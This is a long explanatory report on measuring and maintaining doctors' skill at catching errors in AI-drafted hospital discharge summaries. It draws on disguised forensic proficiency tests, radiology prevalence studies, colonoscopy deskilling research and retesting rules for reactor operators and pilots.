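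Scores that cluster at the pass mark can also suggest gaming. On a test with forty planted errors and a pass mark of 34, scores of 33 and 34 should be about equally common among doctors near that level. If three doctors score 33 and 27 score 34, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Generous marking or letting doctors retake the test until they pass could produce this pattern, but so could a good training programme that keeps teaching people until they reach the mark. The hospital therefore needs to see first attempts as well as final ones.

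The hardest sign to interpret is a rising pass rate with no change in outcomes. Suppose better training raised the share of dangerous drafts that doctors catch from 75% to 80%. Missed errors would fall from about 91 a year to 73. If a fifth of missed errors come to light, the hospital would expect to hear of about 18 a year before the training and 15 after. Because of chance variation, the reported number would stay the same or rise more than a quarter of the time. One year without a drop in reported errors is therefore weak evidence of gaming, but several such years with steadily rising scores would be much stronger evidence.

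| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on announced tests than on disguised ones | The disguised cases were harder, or came with less time or different instructions | Use matched cases with the same time limit and instructions |
| Gains that vanish on fresh cases | The fresh cases are harder, or people didn't try because nothing was at stake | Give both sets to newcomers, with the same stakes for each |
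| Scores bunched just above the pass mark | Training continued until people reached the mark, or examiners properly re-marked near misses | Compare first attempts, and have someone who doesn't know the pass mark re-mark a sample |
| Implausible speed | The candidate is an expert, or the software recorded the time wrongly | Watch the candidate work on new cases at the same speed and explain the answers |
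| Rising passes with unchanged outcomes | Known errors are too few to show a change, patients are more complicated, or staff report more of the errors they find | Have experts check a random sample of signed summaries each year by the same rules, allowing for how complicated the patients are |

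## Measuring competence in live work

People often work differently when they know someone is testing them. An employer who wants to know how well doctors check drafts in routine work therefore has to test them during that work, with cases they can't tell apart from the rest.

In older laboratory comparisons, the gap between announced and disguised samples ranged from almost nothing to 27 percentage points. Open observation can also have a large effect in hospitals. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compares staff who were watched openly with staff who were watched covertly. (The *Hawthorne effect* is people's tendency to behave differently when watched.) Compliance with hand-cleaning rules was 24 percentage points higher under open observation, and earlier studies had found gaps of 7 to 34 points. The effect also varied by occupation, so a hospital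 that only watches people openly could misjudge which staff most need to improve.

Disguised cases are also one of the few ways to detect misconduct, as Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards point out in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (2020).

### How a Houston laboratory disguises its tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center analyses evidence mainly for the city's police. In 2015 it began secretly adding invented cases to its examiners' work, starting with blood samples from supposed drunk drivers. By 2018 it was aiming for these cases to make up 5% of each section's caseload. The programme is still running, and in 2025 it sent the toxicology section about 150 disguised cases, according to the center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

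*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a quality team, separate from the examiners, prepares most of the test cases. The team buys blood with a known alcohol content, or obtains drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy, and invents a suspect with a name, date of birth and address. Ordinary details have been the hardest to imitate. Examiners spotted some cases because the handwriting on the forms was too neat, so the team began writing messily or with the other hand. They spotted others because the bullets looked too clean or the fingerprints on a crowbar were where nobody would normally hold one. One examiner correctly suspected a gun because it "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

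The team then enters the case by the normal route. It gets a police case number, takes the item to the police property room for a barcode, and requests the analysis in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. It tells the officer about each request so that an examiner who phones with a question doesn't discover that the officer has never heard of the case.

Only the quality team can see in the laboratory's software which cases are tests. Examiners know that the programme exists. An examiner who correctly identifies a test and explains what gave it away wins a coffee-shop gift card, while a wrong guess costs a dollar. The explanations help the team make better cases, though Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward has made examiners hyperaware of the programme. By the end of 2018, examiners had completed 901 disguised cases and identified 51 of them, or 6%. The share was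 higher for drugs (31 of 284) and firearms (3 of 25).

The laboratory also has to stop test cases from affecting real investigations. It limits fingerprint tests to property and nonviolent crimes because it searches prints from those cases only in a local database, where it has permission to register volunteers under false names. For DNA, it checks profiles against an internal list of staff and purchased samples, which should keep test profiles out of CODIS, the national DNA database. However, the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the laboratory reported accidentally uploading two test profiles to CODIS. The commission took no further action, citing the laboratory's own analysis of the cause and its corrections.

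The team scoring a test can be wrong about the correct answer. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The team had contaminated the sample while preparing it. A narrow definition of success can also hide mistakes. The laboratory rated all 901 cases satisfactory, although in one of them a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination. The laboratory has since added a third check for such requests.

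### The firearms and fingerprint results

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl et al., 2022) reports on 51 disguised cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Eleven examiners made 570 determinations, mostly about whether the same gun had fired two bullets or two cartridge cases. The laboratory rated none of the determinations unsatisfactory. The laboratory couldn't establish the true answer for 12 of them, and the results for the other 558 are below.

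| True answer | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 37 | 106 (74%) | 0 |
| Item unfit for comparison | 29 | 0 | 0 |

Neuman and colleagues report that 40.3% of comparisons with a definite true answer were inconclusive. That figure is the 225 inconclusive answers divided by all 558 determinations, including the 29 items that were unfit for comparison. Without those items, the share is 42.5%.

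The absence of wrong answers is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than 570 determinations might suggest, because examiners gave a definite answer on only 37 of the different-gun pairs. Although all 37 were right, the error rate among such answers could still be up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater still because one bullet can appear in several comparisons.

The results also reflect the work of pairs of examiners, not individuals. A second examiner verifies every comparison and can normally see the first examiner's conclusion. After the laboratory adopted a formal policy on consultations in 2018, it documented only one disguised case in which the two had reached different conclusions. Hundl and colleagues describe 40 verifications in which the second examiner couldn't see the first conclusion, and eight of those led to a discussion of differences. The two sets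 of cases weren't matched, so harder evidence may explain part of the contrast. But seeing the first conclusion may also incline the second examiner to agree, and the same may be true of a pharmacist who reviews a draft that a doctor has already approved. To assess an individual doctor, the hospital should record the doctor's decision before anyone else sees the draft.

In the fingerprint results, the main weakness was the database search. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) analysed 376 prints from 144 disguised cases over about two and a half years. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person. According to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, they overlooked the true source only twice when it was on the database's list of candidates. But when the true source was in the database, the search listed it only 41.7%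 of the time. An announced test that hands the examiner both prints can't reveal this problem. Likewise, a doctor could check a draft perfectly against the documents an AI retrieved, even though the AI had failed to retrieve the one that mattered.

### What an inconclusive answer should count as

The Houston laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if it is technically sound. Neuman and colleagues compare such an answer to the detection limit of a drug test, because some bullets are too damaged or poorly marked for anyone to decide, and forcing an answer could cause errors. They also deliberately chose difficult cases, so their rate doesn't represent ordinary casework. Critics object to counting a refusal to answer as correct. The statistician Maria Cuellar, quoted in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), says that a student who wrote "inconclusive" in an exam obviously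 wouldn't know the answer.

The result can depend heavily on how inconclusive answers are scored. On the different-gun pairs, the error rate is zero if they count as correct and 74% if they count as wrong. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) separates two questions that a single error rate combines: whether the examiner followed the method, and how well the method distinguishes same-gun pairs from different-gun pairs. An examiner can follow a method faithfully even if it rarely produces an answer.

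*How to make better forensic decisions* applies signal detection theory to the problem. An examiner who may answer "inconclusive" has two thresholds instead of one, and gives that answer for every case that falls between them. Mistakes are most likely in these cases, so high accuracy on the rest is weak evidence of how the examiner would do on hard ones.

In the Houston cases, inconclusive answers were 2.4 times as common when the guns were different as when they were the same. A court that treats an inconclusive answer as neutral could therefore overlook evidence that helps the defendant.

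Examiners may also answer "inconclusive" more often when they recognise a test. The psychologist Nicholas Scurich led a reanalysis of the Houston data, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025). Undark reports that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" on cases they had recognised as tests. If that is right, announced tests that accept inconclusive answers will make examiners look more accurate than they are. But only three of the 11 examiners had recognised tests, and the journal is investigating concerns about the paper. The recognised cases may also have differed in other ways; for example, evidence that looks artificial could be harder to compare.

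In the discharge-summary example, a query to the pharmacist or the ward is the equivalent of an inconclusive answer. The hospital can find out where a query would have led, so it should count an error as caught if the query would have corrected it before the patient left, and as missed otherwise. An expert should also record beforehand whether the patient's record contains enough information to settle the case. Houston didn't do this consistently in the early years, which made its inconclusive answers harder to interpret.

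### Why few laboratories do this

Disguised tests were rare in the most recent US government survey that reformers cite. CSAFE reports that in 2014, 97% of the country's 409 publicly funded forensic laboratories did some kind of proficiency testing, but only 10% used disguised tests. State and local laboratories were much less likely to use them than federal ones. CSAFE adds that the overall share of laboratories using disguised tests had not changed for a decade.

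The cost of supplies doesn't explain this. Hundl and colleagues report that Houston spent about $30,000 on materials for disguised tests in 2018, nearly all of it on blood tubes, and about $28,000 on announced tests from outside suppliers. Labour costs more, since they estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff, whom a small laboratory may be unable to spare.

Realism is also a continuing problem. Peter Stout, who runs the Houston laboratory, told Undark that the quality team was still working out how to make bullets look as if they had gone through a person and hit a wall. Laboratory directors who met CSAFE's researchers in 2018 also wanted a way to keep test results from being released as real ones, and weren't sure what they should measure. These problems are easier to solve for text than for bullets, because software can produce a realistic draft, record what happens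 to it, and block its release.

### Planting errors in AI drafts

Houston can use made-up cases because its firearms examiners don't meet the people behind the evidence, but a ward doctor would notice a patient who didn't exist. The hospital can instead add errors to a few of the drafts for real patients.

Experts would have to check about 5,000 drafts to find 100 of the AI's own errors, but they would only have to check 100 drafts to plant 100 errors. If the hospital plants an error in one of every 50 drafts, doctors see about one planted error a day in addition to one of the AI's own. This roughly doubles the error rate, from 2% to 4%.

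Each planted error could go through these steps.

1. An expert checks a real draft against the patient's record, and the software stores the correct version.
2. The expert adds one error to a copy, of a kind that the AI has made before. The record and the prescriptions stay as they are.
3. The software places the copy in the doctor's normal queue, at the normal time.
4. When the doctor signs, corrects or queries the copy, the software records the decision and blocks the copy from going any further.
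5. The software tells the doctor about the planted error and presents the correct version for signature.

The last step has to follow immediately, because a doctor who has just found a wrong dose may phone the ward to change the patient's treatment. The pharmacist on call also needs a way to look up planted errors, for the same reason that Houston informs its police officers. The hospital can check how realistic the planted errors are by mixing them with an equal number of natural ones and asking doctors to guess which are which. If the doctors are right about half the time, the planted errors are realistic enough.

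Some hospitals may use a second AI to highlight suspicious passages in the drafts. Gan and Gan argue that detection tests can reveal both automation bias and cases where an automated checker fails without raising an alert. These hospitals could therefore plant some errors that the second AI highlights and others that it doesn't. Doctors who catch nine in ten of the highlighted errors but only three in ten of the others are depending on the highlights.

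With 30 doctors sharing the work, each would meet about 12 planted errors a year. That is too few to certify anyone, because a doctor with a true hit rate of 90% could easily score anywhere from 75% to 100%. For the hospital as a whole, 365 planted errors a year would measure the hit rate to within about three percentage points. Planted errors are better for monitoring the whole arrangement than for deciding who may sign alone. A doctor who misses several in a row could take the announced test again.

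### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists by planting cases in live work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

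The prevalence effect seems to come largely from a change of threshold. People who rarely find anything need to be more suspicious before they act, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. This may be why Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, found no significant effect when they varied the prevalence of abnormalities from 2% to 28%. Their measure of accuracy, like d′, is meant to be independent of the threshold.

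An announced test in which half the drafts contain errors will therefore probably overstate the share that doctors catch on the wards. Planting errors in live work reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it also makes errors more common. Doctors may catch a larger share of errors, including natural ones, when 4% of drafts contain errors than when 2% do. That is good for patients, but the measured hit rate then applies only while the planting continues. The hospital could plant an error in one of every 50 drafts in some months and one of every 200 in others, then compare the hit rates.

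Airports have long used planted targets. *Threat image projection* software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, so no weapon has to enter the airport. The machine soon shows the screener whether they caught a projected threat, missed one, or stopped a bag that had none. A screener who stops a bag with a real weapon therefore learns at once that it isn't a test.

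Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, examined whether airports could use these records to judge individuals. They recommended combining many results for each screener, using a large library of representative threats, and allowing for factors that make a threat harder to spot, such as the angle of the object and how cluttered the bag is. The same advice applies to assessing how well people check AI drafts.

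### Consent, trust and escaped errors

Doctors should agree to the programme before it starts, though they can't know when the errors will appear. The hospital should tell them roughly how often it plants errors, who sees the results, and how it will use those results. Keeping the whole programme secret would be impractical, because the first doctor to learn of a planted error would tell the others, and the programme would look like a trap. Patients have an interest too, since the errors are in drafts of their letters. The hospital should explain the programme publicly and have someone outside the quality team review its risks.

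Disciplining doctors for a single miss would also distort the measurement, because they would start querying every draft or looking for signs of a test rather than for errors. Houston's gift cards carry a mild form of this risk, because they reward examiners for recognising a test, not for analysing the evidence well.

Planted errors can also distort doctors' trust in the AI. A doctor who finds two errors a month without knowing that one was planted will think the AI is about twice as unreliable as it is. Telling doctors about each planted error prevents this and gives them an accurate list of the AI's own errors to report to the supplier.

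The greatest danger is that a planted error reaches a patient. If doctors miss 10% of 365 planted errors a year, only the hospital's safeguard stops the remaining 37 or so from going out. Software that fails once in a thousand times would let one through about every 27 years. A staff member who removes the errors by hand and forgets one in 50 would let one through about every 16 months. The hospital should have two independent barriers, such as the block on the planted copy and an automatic comparison of every outgoing letter with the verified version. It should use the most dangerous errors, such as daily methotrexate, only in drills and announced tests.

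The hospital has to weigh this risk against the errors the programme prevents. If planting raised the hit rate on natural errors from 90% to 92%, doctors would catch about seven more dangerous drafts a year. With good software, that benefit would greatly exceed the expected harm from escapes, but the margin would be much smaller with removal by hand. Patients might also reasonably object more to an error the hospital created deliberately than to a natural one.

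### Do test scores predict live performance?

Most employers will still rely mainly on announced tests, so they need to know whether people who do well on them also do well at work. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares a proficiency test to a calibration check on an instrument. An instrument that fails the check can't be trusted, but one that passes may still give wrong readings in the field.

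*The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared nine radiologists' readings of mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory, where their decisions could not affect a patient. The laboratory set included mammograms they had previously read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. For an employer, the wider spread in the laboratory is as troubling as the lower average, because it suggests that a test can exaggerate the differences between people.

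This result may not contradict the study by Evans and colleagues, whose radiologists missed fewer cancers outside the clinic. That comparison concerns missed cancers, whereas Gur and colleagues also took into account how often radiologists wrongly recalled healthy women. A radiologist who recalls more women will find more cancers without necessarily being better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

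A test that gets the average wrong could still rank people correctly. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) examined this by giving 83 radiologists each one of four sets of 109 mammograms. For sets with 15 cancers that were hard to find, the share of cancers radiologists caught in the test correlated at 0.46 with the share they caught in practice (95% range 0.16 to 0.69). For sets with 30 cancers, the correlation was close to zero. The first figure is imprecise, but it supports making the errors in a test hard to find and fairly rare. A hospital that does so will need a longer test to include enough errors.

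Studies of medical exams have found modest links with later outcomes. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 Canadian doctors and found that a communication score two standard deviations lower went with a 38% higher rate of complaints. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the doctors had no such link. Neither study proves that the skills tested caused the difference, because doctors who do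 well in exams may differ in other ways.

A good test can still correlate weakly with live results. Suppose the hospital's doctors have true hit rates that average 90% and typically vary by five percentage points. Over 12 planted errors, luck alone makes a doctor's result vary by almost nine points. Even a test that measured skill perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with a year of live results. A good but imperfect test, with a correlation of 0.5 with true skill, would correlate at only about 0.25 with those results.

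Selection also weakens the measured link between test scores and live results. Doctors who fail don't sign alone, so the hospital has no comparable live results for them. If half of the candidates pass, a correlation of 0.5 among all candidates shrinks to about 0.33 among those who passed. If nearly everyone passes, the correlation shrinks only slightly, but there are too few failures to compare with the passes.

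Harmful events are even less informative, because few are discovered. Suppose the better-scoring half of the doctors catch 92% of dangerous drafts and the others 88%. If a fifth of the misses became known, the hospital would expect to hear of about three a year from the first group and four from the second. In more than a third of years, it would hear of at least as many from the first group as from the second. Gray and colleagues could detect an 8% difference in deaths because they had data on about 455,000 hospital stays.

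A single hospital can't do much to validate its test, because a correlation of 0.25 is hard to distinguish from zero among 30 doctors. Ten similar hospitals that used the same test and planted errors in the same way would have 300 doctors, enough to detect that correlation within a year.

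## Deciding how often to practise and retest

A doctor who passes the hospital's test has shown what they could do that week, but the hospital relies on the result for months, while the AI drafts every summary and the doctor rarely writes one. How soon to retest depends on how quickly skill fades with so little practice, and the evidence on that is thin and disputed.

### Does unaided skill fall?

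The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics track the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% range 1.6 to 10.5).

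This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions the season, longer trends and a different mix of patients. One recorded difference should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas and the share of patients who were women fell from 62% to 55%. Zhou is more concerned about differences that nobody recorded and about how long doctors spent looking. The study didn't report that time, and doctors in a hurry find fewer adenomas with or without AI.

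*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures, which didn't decline significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the range of uncertainty only just includes no change. The number of advanced growths stayed level, but there were too few to show whether skill had declined.

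Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have been trying less hard rather than losing skill. The journal later printed several responses, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to draw definitive conclusions.

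Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop. In their trial at three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

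| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group was also gaining ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

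The two studies also differed in whether the doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The hospital's situation is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors will be using the AI until it fails.

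Other colonoscopy studies are more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better independent work, but the study included only six doctors.

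Outside medicine, most of the evidence covers very short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, people did worse without it, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss, and cites another experiment that detected no later loss. How people use the AI also seems to matter. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who received feedback prompting them to reflect on their own thinking did about as well on an unaided test as people who had worked without AI.

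There is less evidence about long periods. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated accounting system, not an AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

A loss of unaided skill is therefore plausible, but none of these studies gives a rate of loss that the hospital could use to schedule its next test, so it will have to measure its own rate.

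### Why a better AI can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan's model offers a way to work out what to measure. In it, an organisation with a better automated checker pays for less practice, so its staff have less skill when the checker fails. This shortfall in skill shrinks as they retrain. The table gives simulated results for three checkers that fail after long service.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
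|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Cutting practice can still look like good management. Averaged over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the worst. A hospital that looked only at its yearly total would not notice this higher miss rate. If it wants a minimum level of safety during interruptions, it has to set a separate requirement for them.

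Organisations have a stronger incentive to cut practice when someone else suffers the harm. When the intermediate checker first fails, an organisation that bears only 30% of the cost of errors catches 23% of them instead of 50%. Hospitals are in a similar position because the patient suffers much of the harm from a wrong dose.

### Working out the reserve

Training that begins after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan illustrate this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose staff need a capability of 1, lose 10% of what they have in each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. They have to make one decision immediately and one in each of the next three periods. If they start at 1, their capability falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729, so they meet the requirement only for the first decision. To meet it for all four, they have to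 start at

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

More generally, if a share *q* of capability survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to take effect, staff who need a capability of *K* must start with at least *K* / *q*^(*L* − 1). They can start lower if earlier training is about to take effect, if working during the outage keeps their skills up, or if qualified help arrives sooner.

Gan and Gan calculate capability by squaring a person's unaided d′ and subtracting 0.25, their assumed squared d′ for people without the training. A capability of 1.372 therefore doesn't mean catching 37% more errors. Suppose the hospital uses a second AI to highlight suspicious passages, and wants doctors to catch 90% of errors without the highlights while wrongly changing 5% of sound drafts. That requires a d′ of 2.926, or a capability of 2.926² − 0.25 = 8.31. Multiplying by 1.372 gives 11.40, which corresponds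 to catching about 96% of errors. Doctors who caught exactly 90% when the highlights failed would catch only about 81% by the fourth decision.

The same arithmetic gives a retest interval. Say doctors catch 96% of errors when they pass, and the minimum is 90%. If they lose 10% of their capability each month without practice, the hospital should retest them after three months. If they lose 3%, it can wait about ten months.

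To find how quickly its own doctors lose skill, the hospital can test the same doctors repeatedly and record how much unaided work they do between tests. It will need to pool their results, because Gan and Gan calculate that even a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect one period's loss in one person. The average score of doctors who passed will also drop at the next test even if nobody has forgotten anything, because some of them passed by luck. The hospital can avoid mistaking this drop for lost skill by using half of the first test to decide who passes and the other half as the starting point for measuring change.

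### Counting practice or testing performance

Some regulators require a minimum amount of recent practice, some require regular tests, and the US rules for nuclear reactor operators require both. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the online text of those rules, requires an operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Operators who fall short can't resume their duties until they have worked 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant. Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written exam in each retraining programme. A new programme starts at least every two years. Each year they practise rare events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, on a simulator if necessary. Those who do badly get accelerated retraining.

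American airline pilots follow a simpler rule based on a count. Gan and Gan report that pilots may not serve unless, in the past 90 days, they have made three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they will fly. A study that Gan and Gan cite gives some support for counting recent practice. Among 126 airline pilots in the study, recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. A count also reveals a long absence immediately, while the effects of that absence may not show up in a yearly test for months.

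But a count is also a proxy, and it may leave out the practice that matters. For example, a pilot can make three takeoffs and landings while the autopilot does most of the flying in between. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this. Only two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

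Asking pilots how much they flew by hand wouldn't have shown whether they were practising enough. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre.

Tests can miss manual skill too. One pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake. To test unaided skill, the hospital itself has to switch off the AI.

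Hours would be an especially poor measure of checking. A doctor who signs fifty drafts unread would get the same credit as one who reads them all, and neither would learn which errors they missed. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to checkers: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that staff must catch, not on hours. This seems sensible, though they acknowledge that no evidence isolates how a change in practice affects later error detection.

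### Switching the AI off

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of ordinary work or simulation with the AI off, and to audit performance separately with and without it. They don't consider every loss of unaided skill harmful. A doctor who lets the AI spot growths may pay more attention to showing it the whole bowel wall. The loss becomes dangerous if the AI is unavailable or wrong and nobody has kept up the old skill. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose regular AI-off sessions for trainees.

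Results from such sessions can mislead if the cases differ. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that clinicians are likely to get more AI support on harder cases, so if those who had the most support later do worse, the difficulty of their cases may be the reason. The paper recommends periodic AI-off checks on matched cases, taking each clinician's starting level into account.

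AI-off sessions, like disguised tests, can also help to distinguish lost skill from lost attention. If doctors do worse in these sessions than on an announced test without the AI, the cause may be their workload or an unclear warning that the AI is off.

Nobody knows how much work people need to do without AI to keep their skills. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) simulated a rule requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI. It preserved 92% more capability than a baseline in which the AI was unavailable 5% of the time. But their 20% is a poor basis for a real rule, because they set the forgetting rate for medicine from a single figure, the drop at the Polish centres, and assumed that the whole drop was lost skill.

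It would also take a lot of doctors' time. If a summary takes 15 minutes to write and five to check, writing ten of the hospital's fifty daily summaries by hand would add 100 minutes a day to the doctors' combined work. Having each of 30 doctors write one a week would add about 43 minutes a day.

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, says that clinicians who use AI need basic competence in the standard procedures. It also calls for monitoring quality indicators before, during and after an AI system is introduced. It says a "washout" period without the AI might be needed to see its effect on doctors' own ability, and that hospitals may consider withdrawing the system if it has unwanted consequences. At least 90% of voters agreed with each of the six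 recommendations, but these rest on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies. The society has not prescribed AI-off sessions, and the statement doesn't say how often to test anyone.

The hospital should test its doctors before switching the AI on. Once they have used it for a year, the hospital can no longer find out how well they worked beforehand.

### Checking that the indicators still work

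A stable indicator is reassuring only if it still reflects the outcome that matters. Doctors with higher adenoma detection rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly they look. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, argues that AI may weaken this link. The AI helps doctors notice tiny adenomas that are already in view, which raises the rate without making the search more thorough.

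According to the letter, examinations without AI in the Japanese study found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The researchers matched similar patients instead of assigning them at random, so the two groups may also have differed in underlying risk. Either way, the detection rate alone would not have shown the difference.

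AI systems also produce new indicators, such as the percentage of the bowel lining that the doctor examined. A World Endoscopy Organization panel of 14 experts from 11 countries wants researchers to evaluate the accuracy and clinical relevance of such indicators before hospitals adopt them widely (ACP Gastroenterology, *Statement offers pragmatic foundation on use of AI in GI endoscopy*, 2025). The panel says they "must be validated against meaningful clinical outcomes", such as missed growths or cancers that appear between examinations (Silva, *First global consensus sets rules for AI in endoscopy*, 2025).

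The hospital will face the same temptation, because its software can easily report how many minutes each doctor spends on a draft and how many drafts they edit. Before relying on these figures, it should use planted errors and an expert check of signed summaries to find out whether doctors who spend longer or edit more drafts miss fewer serious errors. Otherwise, doctors may learn to leave drafts open longer or make needless edits.

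### A schedule for the discharge team

This schedule is for the hospital's 30 doctors after they pass the initial test. The intervals are starting guesses, which the hospital should change once it has measured how quickly its doctors lose skill.

| Activity | How often | What happens after a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking test with 10 faulty and 20 sound drafts, all new | Every three months | A doctor who catches six errors or fewer takes another set within two weeks |
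| Total score from the four checking tests | Every year | A doctor who catches fewer than 34 of 40 errors, or wrongly changes more than 7 of 80 sound drafts, has a second reader until they pass again |
| Planted errors in live drafts | All year, with combined results every three months | The hospital reviews the whole arrangement |
| Writing one summary from the record, with a second reader | Every week, for doctors who cover outages | A doctor who misses a month writes several under supervision |
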